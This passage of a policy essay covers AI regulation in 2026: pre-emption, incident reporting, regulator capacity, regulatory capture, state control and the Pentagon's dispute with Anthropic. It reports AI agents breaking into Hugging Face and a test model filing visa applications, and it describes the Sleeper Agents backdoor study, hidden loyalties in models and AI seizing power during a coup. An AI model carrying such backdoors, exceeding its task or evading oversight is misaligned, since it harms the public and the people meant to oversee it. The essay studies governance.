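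From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. These majorities will let them set the agenda but not make law alone. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which allows a minority of the Senate to block most bills. To override a veto by President Trump if every member voted, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. According to WPXI, lawmakers had not yet agreed on the core ideas of a final bill. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that the president wants to sign. Members of both parties were already trying to attach chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

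### Federal floors and ceilings

*Federal pre-emption* means that a national law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can make its law a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), an earlier draft by the same sponsors would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws.

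Companies have a fair case for one national rule. If two states required different tests in different formats, a developer's safety team could spend its time on paperwork. A strict state could also decide for the rest of the country. If California capped recursive self-improvement, a company in San Francisco could not limit the slowdown to its Californian customers. It would have to slow down for everyone or move, and people in the other 49 states would have had no vote on the cap.

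But if the federal law is weak, a ceiling stops states from adopting stronger rules, and Congress is slow to update its laws. A weak federal law passed in 2027 could block California's proposed emergency shutdown power and provide no substitute. States also try different rules and learn from one another, which is useful when nobody knows which rules work. A floor therefore seems better while federal standards are new. Congress could still write a single reporting format for all states, which would remove much of the paperwork without lowering any state's standards.

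Whether federal law should override state AI laws remains in dispute. A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and pre-empt state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's October draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. Six weeks later Amodei described his principles as a minimum and, according to Mowshowitz, opposed broad pre-emption. Either Anthropic changed its position or it considers the overrides in its October draft narrow.

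The president has tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, presents a bill to repeal the order.

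### Power without an AI law

The Super Intelligence Force had no AI law to rely on when it demanded on 9 October 2026 that companies report AI incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The Force called reporting a national security obligation but mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement in its statement.

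The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about hacks and other failures. The leaders warned that late notice and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

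Companies have reasons to obey anyway. Each frontier developer wants something from the government, such as contracts, permits or freedom to sell abroad, so officials don't need to threaten a fine. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and the June export order kept the company's newest models off the market from 12 June to 1 July. Officials also don't need to say in advance what they might do, which makes it hard for companies to plan.

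The administration reviews unreleased models on similar terms. The president's order of 2 June set up a framework in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet Hashim and colleagues describe the approval system in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. A developer may refuse a voluntary review, but it has known since June that the Commerce Department can take a new model off the market within days.

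This power works quickly because it skips most of the steps a new AI regulator would have to follow. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review, so a company has few ways to fight an export order. But Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so it gives the Commerce Department only a weak basis for stopping a model that only Americans can use. A developer that could reliably check its customers' nationality, as Anthropic apparently could not in June, might keep serving Americans under the same order.

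Under informal approval, a company also can't know in advance what will satisfy officials, because they have published no standard that a model must meet. An official who approves a model in March can object to it in April. The reviews depend on the president, who prefers self-policing and could end them whenever he liked. A court would also have more trouble upholding a punishment for late reporting if no law required the report.

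Another difficulty is that a company that reports an incident to the Force produces evidence that victims could use to sue it. The Force could ask federal agencies to be lenient with companies that report promptly, but only legislation could take away a victim's right to sue in a state court. Protecting a company from being sued over the *report* would encourage honesty with little harm to victims. If the law instead barred suits over the *incident*, victims would have to bear the losses from the company's mistake.

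### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer trains a model that is excellent at cyberattacks and AI research. It never sells the model, but its staff run thousands of copies inside the company to design its next model. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used a model that OpenAI had not released.

Laws that depend on a release mostly don't cover this model. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. If the developer planned to sell the model later, its duties would cover the risks that arose during development. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a company that never released a model would not need it.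 The Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing, so, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it might not cover the break-in that prompted it.

California's SB 53 covers AI models, but only by requiring developers to provide information about their risks. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to switch off a model, even if a summary shows that it is dangerous. New York's law is closely modeled on California's. Illinois's auditors could check whether a company does what it promised, but not until 2028.

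Export controls affect AI models only incidentally. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The Commerce Department could disrupt an internal project in the same way, since many AI researchers are not American citizens, but the remaining staff and the AI agents could continue the work.

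Two of the four bills would let the government stop internal use. Crowell & Moring report that an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that helps to build a more dangerous successor might not meet that condition, because the danger might not arise until two models later. The SAFE AI Act fits this case better, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and CAISI could require that people keep overseeing the research. Amodei's proposal also calls for a risk assessment before internal use.

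A regulator can't use even these powers on a model it doesn't know exists. Customers notice when a released model misbehaves, but only the company's staff and monitoring software can catch an internal one, and OpenAI missed the July attack despite having both. Evaluators working inside the company could discover such a model early if they could see how the company used its computing power. Otherwise the first warning may have to come from an employee. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it within the company.

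## Whether regulators can know enough and stay independent

A regulator that hears about a dangerous internal model from an employee still has to judge how dangerous it is and what to do about it. Many people doubt that a public body could do this well. Their argument goes:

1. Regulators know less about AI models than the companies that build them.
2. AI changes faster than governments can write or amend rules.
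3. AI companies use their money, knowledge and contacts to shape the rules that bind them.
4. Public regulation of AI will therefore be wrong, late or captured.

All three premises contain some truth. But to conclude that governments should leave AI alone, a sceptic also has to show that whoever decides instead would do better.

### What regulators can know

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

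The European Commission faced the early problem when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add those duties during the negotiations. A cap on computing power illustrates the later problem. In 2021 it would have disrupted a few research projects. Now that Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, a strict cap would hurt its suppliers and shareholders as well. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised people to prefer choices whose mistakes they could easily correct.

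How much a regulator knows also depends on how much its government spends. The comparison below uses figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and a NIST vacancy notice (2025). NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026.

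| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | About 145, of whom about 35 to 37 oversee the most powerful models | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| **Budget** | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in autumn 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
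| **Pay** | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 adverts | Fixed EU pay scales | $120,579 to $195,200 in a December 2025 advert |
| **Access to models** | Before release, by agreement | By legal demand | Before release, by agreement |

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every two hours in the first nine months of 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, but his own bill would provide $20 million. Dagens PS reports that the EU's AI Office will probably need more than 150 people to oversee the most powerful models, and that rigid pay scales slow its hiring.

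The British institute shows that a public body can find problems a developer has missed. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that CAISI found. But the institute depends on companies' consent and can't order them to fix anything. The EU's AI Office has fewer specialists but can demand answers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and more than 30 companies received requests about training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

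A regulator doesn't have to know as much as a developer. A tax inspector can notice that a company's accounts don't add up without knowing how to run the company. Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge, because nobody has settled how to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An evaluator who doesn't examine every step can miss a serious mistake the agent made before booking the right flight.

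Hiring people who know the industry well can also make a government body less independent. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist has led teams at AI developers. The EU chose someone further from the industry to head its unit for the most powerful models. According to tportal, he made his career in telecoms policy and has no direct experience of AI safety. In the United States, Paul Christiano was CAISI's head of AI safety two months before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He may make the Foundation a better overseer, but officials who might later work for a developer, or with one, have a reason not to antagonise it.

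CAISI also needs independence from politicians. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials say the administration has asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention.

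### Slow laws and fast models

The AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, 51 months after the Act was proposed. The Commission could not enforce those duties for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), 63 months after the proposal. California was much faster. SB 53 took effect a year after a state senator introduced it in January 2025, and nearly two years after the introduction of its stricter predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

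OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so its numbered generations have been about two and a half years apart. By that measure, the EU took about two generations to pass and enforce its law, and California took less than half of one. But the models change faster than this suggests, because OpenAI also releases updates between generations and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026. A legislature could not keep up if it rewrote its law for each update.

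Legislators can prepare for models that don't exist yet by giving regulators powers that take effect when a model crosses a set threshold. The EU's computing threshold, for example, is the same for every model, regardless of who builds it or what it can do. This gives developers certainty, but the threshold becomes a less reliable measure of danger as they learn to build more capable models with the same computing power. Granting powers in advance also weakens democratic control, because neither legislators nor their voters have seen the models those powers will cover.

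Lawmakers can also delegate the details to officials. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. This is much faster than passing a new law. But developers can't be sure which rules will apply when a long training run ends, and unelected officials make choices that may matter more than the text of the law. American agencies have had less freedom to fill in such details since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

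An *expiry date* guards against obsolete rules by making a law lapse unless the legislature renews it. This returns the decision to elected politicians, but companies may put off costly safeguards if they expect the law to lapse. A useful law can also lapse by accident. On 30 September 2025, a widely supported American law on sharing information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily. For AI, it would be safer to let detailed technical requirements expire while keeping the regulator's power to stop a dangerous model.

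### How companies shape the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Suppose a rule is worth $200 million to each of five developers and costs each of 100 million households $20. Households lose $1 billion more than the developers gain, but no household will hire a lobbyist over $20, while each developer would spend millions to get the rule. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, and states where trucks competed more directly with railways tended to set stricter limits.

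Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI often work for the dominant companies. Delegated rule-making gives these companies another chance to influence regulation. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not.

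Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers think about, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, and seven each mentioned the industry's high status and its influence on the media. These counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy.

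The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. Stigler's theory led economists to look for rules that protect established companies, but an industry can also benefit if nobody regulates it.

The 2026 elections showed how much money the AI industry could spend to influence regulation. *Super PACs* are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to federal election records reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its affiliated non-profit has opposed state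 AI rules and supported federal pre-emption, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Public First Action, a rival group that favours more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which takes the figure from Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and lost his primary in June. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

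Voters could easily have missed that AI super PACs funded some campaign adverts. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. The spending could still influence policy, because legislators who watched the campaign against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill.

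Private access to officials may matter more than adverts. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Regulatory capture would look like this, but the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying caused the decision, since officials may have had their own reasons to want China to buy American chips.

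### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Large developers sometimes ask for regulation, and their critics suspect that they want to keep out competitors. A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic about an hour's revenue, but it would cost a start-up that earns $50 million a year a tenth of its annual revenue. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Licensing could have helped OpenAI keep out competitors, but he also asked senators not to burden smaller companies.

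*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. It also argues that other groups could capture an AI regulator. For example, lawyers, teachers and doctors might want rules that protect their work from AI.

A developer's choices are better evidence of its sincerity than its public statements, because a selfish company and a worried one would both say they care about safety. A company that wants to hold back rivals is likely to oppose exemptions for small developers and to prefer fixed costs, such as licence fees, to duties that grow with a model's power. A sincerely worried company is likely to accept rules that constrain the leading developer most, follow them before the law requires it, and keep supporting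 them after it takes the lead, and its private drafts are likely to match its speeches.

Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, whose main duties spare smaller companies, and it let METR's evaluators in before any law required it. Both count against the theory that it mainly wants to burden small rivals. But its October draft bill would have made it hard for the government to block a model and would have overridden some state laws. This is closer to the capture feared by the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, in which a company supports regulation but tries to keep it weak. Anthropic's motives matter less than the rule itself, since a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rule it supports is good.

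### Regulation and its alternatives

Even a regulator that makes many mistakes can be better than none. Suppose, with illustrative numbers again, that every release brings a benefit of 4, but a dangerous model also causes 10 of harm. The regulator misjudges 30 percent of both safe and dangerous models, and blocking a model loses the whole benefit. It still does better than no regulator if more than about 22 percent of models are dangerous. If a dangerous model causes 100 of harm, that threshold falls to just under 2 percent. The case for an error-prone regulator is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones, such as a chatbot's bad advice.

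Capture changes this calculation because it makes the mistakes one-sided. A fully captured regulator would approve every model its favoured companies wanted to release. The public would be no safer than it would be without a regulator, but might feel safer, and could lose the products of smaller companies that the regulator kept out. To reduce the risk of capture, Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise within government, funding AI research and policy work independently of the industry, and requiring more transparency. For example, a levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised $33 million, more than three times CAISI's annual budget. The law would have to fix the rate, or Anthropic could threaten the regulator's funding by lobbying for a cut.

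The alternatives have the same three weaknesses to different degrees. Developers know their models best and can act fastest, but they bear only part of the harm they cause. Auditors may know a great deal but go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Courts are harder for one industry to capture, but they usually act after the damage is done. Without an AI regulator, people also try to influence whichever officials are making the decisions. Transformer describes the Commerce Department's June action against Mythos and Fable as the result of "a war of influence" among people the president listened to, including cabinet members, advisers and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little effect. A regulator legally required to publish its reasons could have made the same mistake, but outsiders could have challenged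 its evidence.

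## Control by the state and the concentration of power

In June the Commerce Department had the power to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but not to tell the company what to build instead. Some people want governments to be able to direct what AI companies build, or to build the most capable models themselves.

### Four kinds of state control

A state *regulates* developers when it sets limits and lets them choose freely within those limits, as California does with SB 53. It *commands* them when it tells them what to build or whom to serve but leaves the companies with their owners. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes a mild form of command, in which developers would promise the president to spend at least 75 percent of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public instead of on self-improvement, and a federal science programme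 would direct some of that computing power at cancer. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is harsher because it lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

A state can also own AI developers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and explains in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he means expropriation, not a rescue of the owners. American law makes expropriation difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, more than a quarter of annual federal spending. Ownership also wouldn't settle who makes the decisions,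 since a government could own OpenAI and leave Altman in charge, or dictate every training run without owning any shares.

Finally, a state can *replace* private developers with a public project, or set one up beside them. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Henry Ford bid in 1921 for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River. Congress rejected the bid and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Advocates of public control over computing, electricity and data cite this precedent. The TVA served one region while private companies supplied most of the country, so a public AI body modeled on it could leave private developers in business.

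### A Manhattan Project or a CERN

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime project in which the US Army built the atomic bomb. But the commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts to leading AI and cloud companies, so its plan was closer to commanding developers than to replacing them.

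Others take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. Twelve states founded CERN, each member has one vote on its council, and its founding treaty bars military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that published everything could do valuable research on safety or medicine, but it could not safely build a model that was very good at cyberattacks, because publishing the weights would give the model to everyone. A CERN for AI would also need far more money than CERN, whose annual budget is roughly what Anthropic earned every two weeks in the first nine months of 2026.

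Supporters of state direction give three main reasons. Intelligence agencies have long experience of protecting secrets from foreign spies, which most of a developer's staff lack. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive such as Mark Zuckerberg. And a single national project would end the race between domestic companies.

A government's democratic mandate to run an AI project is weaker than it looks if the project is secret, because voters can't judge a project they don't know about. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project while most of its members did not know what it was for, and Truman, who had been vice-president, learned the details only after he became president.

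A merger would end the domestic race but not the international one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if five American teams and one Chinese team race without knowing anyone's capability, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67 percent. If the American teams merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger is under military command and raises enmity to 1, because each country fears the other's weapon, the risk falls only to 50 percent. Most of the benefit depends on how the rival government reacts.

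Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the bomb had a single customer, while hospitals, schools and shops use the same general models that armies want. Adam Thierer observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people have demanded central management in every major technological revolution. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, though they can sometimes be right. A more serious objection is that a public project would give the most powerful AI to people who already command the police and the army.

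### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders and clerks to process arrests, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn somebody. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, after the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament.

Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying secret. If AI systems do the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60 percent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so both obedience and refusal can spread quickly.

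Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd have each had to decide whether to obey, whereas copies of one AI model would probably all respond the same way. Whoever trains the model therefore decides in advance whether thousands of copies would obey such an order.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power.

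In the simplest case, a head of state orders the armed forces to adopt AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever is at the top of the chain of command. Each purchase could look like ordinary modernisation, since soldiers are supposed to obey as well. The difference between soldiers and these systems would matter only when the leader gave an unlawful order and nobody was left to refuse it.

A chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy could also train a model to secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests. If that model later helped to train its successors, it could pass on this hidden loyalty, and an army might unknowingly deploy one of them years afterwards. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that this is technically possible. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when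 told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But this trigger was simple, and a loyalty that could guide a coup would have to be much subtler.

The third danger is exclusive access. A developer that automated its research might pull far ahead of its rivals within months. If only a few people could use its best system, they would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers. They could use it without needing to tell any colleague what they had asked for.

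Private control does not remove these dangers. Developers are best placed to hide a loyalty in a model, and a founder whom no one can dismiss faces few internal obstacles. But a private developer has no army, and a government that buys AI from several competing companies cannot easily get all of them to build in the same loyalty. A single public project would remove both limits. It would also leave fewer outside experts who understood frontier models well enough to notice a problem.

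#### Remedies and objections

Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help anyone seize power, including the developer's own executives and the head of state. Outside auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties, and internal security would stop a small group from tampering with training. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several bodies instead of reserving them for a few insiders. Armed forces would buy from more than one supplier so that no single corrupted model could control everything.

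A model that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful. During a real insurrection, a president's legitimate order to deploy troops might resemble the start of a coup, and a mistaken refusal could leave the country undefended. The model could pass doubtful orders to human officers, which takes time but keeps some people in the chain of command. Auditors have no reliable way to find a well-hidden loyalty in a model, so a clean audit would not prove that the model was safe.

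Sharing capabilities gives more people the chance to steal or misuse them. This is a strong objection to handing out a model's weights, but a much weaker one to letting a legislature's investigators use the model under supervision on the developer's own computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that armies adopt technology slowly and that nobody can yet replace 90 officers with software. That may well remain true for years. But governments sign defence contracts long before they depend on the equipment, and these protections would be hard to add once a leader relied on the systems.

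A human coup using AI and a seizure of power by AI itself may go together, though some people who worry most about the second might see the first as the lesser evil. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems with the work, and could not easily use other people to supervise those systems at the same time. A misaligned system would then have an unusually good opportunity to seize power.

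### Losing control with no usurper

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or an AI revolt. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. This can happen without anyone intending it, as companies automate because their competitors do and ministries automate because AI is faster and cheaper than their staff.

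AI could weaken voters' influence over government by changing where tax revenue comes from. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so a government that impoverished its workers would soon run short of money. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, officials would have more to fear from upsetting those companies than from neglecting voters. Some oil-rich governments are already in a similar position, because they can pay their soldiers without taxing their citizens much. People would still have the right to vote, but it would be harder to make a government respect the result.

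Looking for hidden loyalties in AI systems would not help here, since every system might be doing what its owner asked. Nationalisation might not help either, because a government that owned the AI companies would depend even less on its citizens' work and taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this hypothesis, along with other gradual scenarios, for assuming that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing influence can see some of it happening. They can strike, sue or vote for a pause while they still have the power to enforce one, as American voters began to do over data centres in 2026. Still, a slow loss gives them no obvious moment to act, and each step may bring cheaper services that they would not want to give up.

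### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the mostly undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal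 Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a supplier whose products endanger national security systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the department without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

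The department made its formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the memorandum justifying them, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". Anthropic sued five days later. It had to bring two cases because the department had relied on two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

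| | **Section 3252** | **FASCSA** |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct creates the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| **Position in late November** | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

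Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent, because it had treated Anthropic as essential to national security when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but as a danger when it made the designation.

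The Washington judges disagreed about what counts as a risk. The majority held that FASCSA requires no hostile intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The possibility that Claude might refuse to co-operate during an operation was enough, and Claude had already refused some requests from staff using the commercial version at another agency. The majority also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it spoke out about AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA did require malicious intent.

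The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If unpredictability makes a supplier a risk, every frontier developer is one, and officials can choose which to exclude. In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic said the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

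On 18 November, the government asked the full court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

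The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. It lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts, but according to Mondaq, contractors need not remove the products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The dispute did not end Anthropic's work for the government. The National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos by April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

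### The government's case

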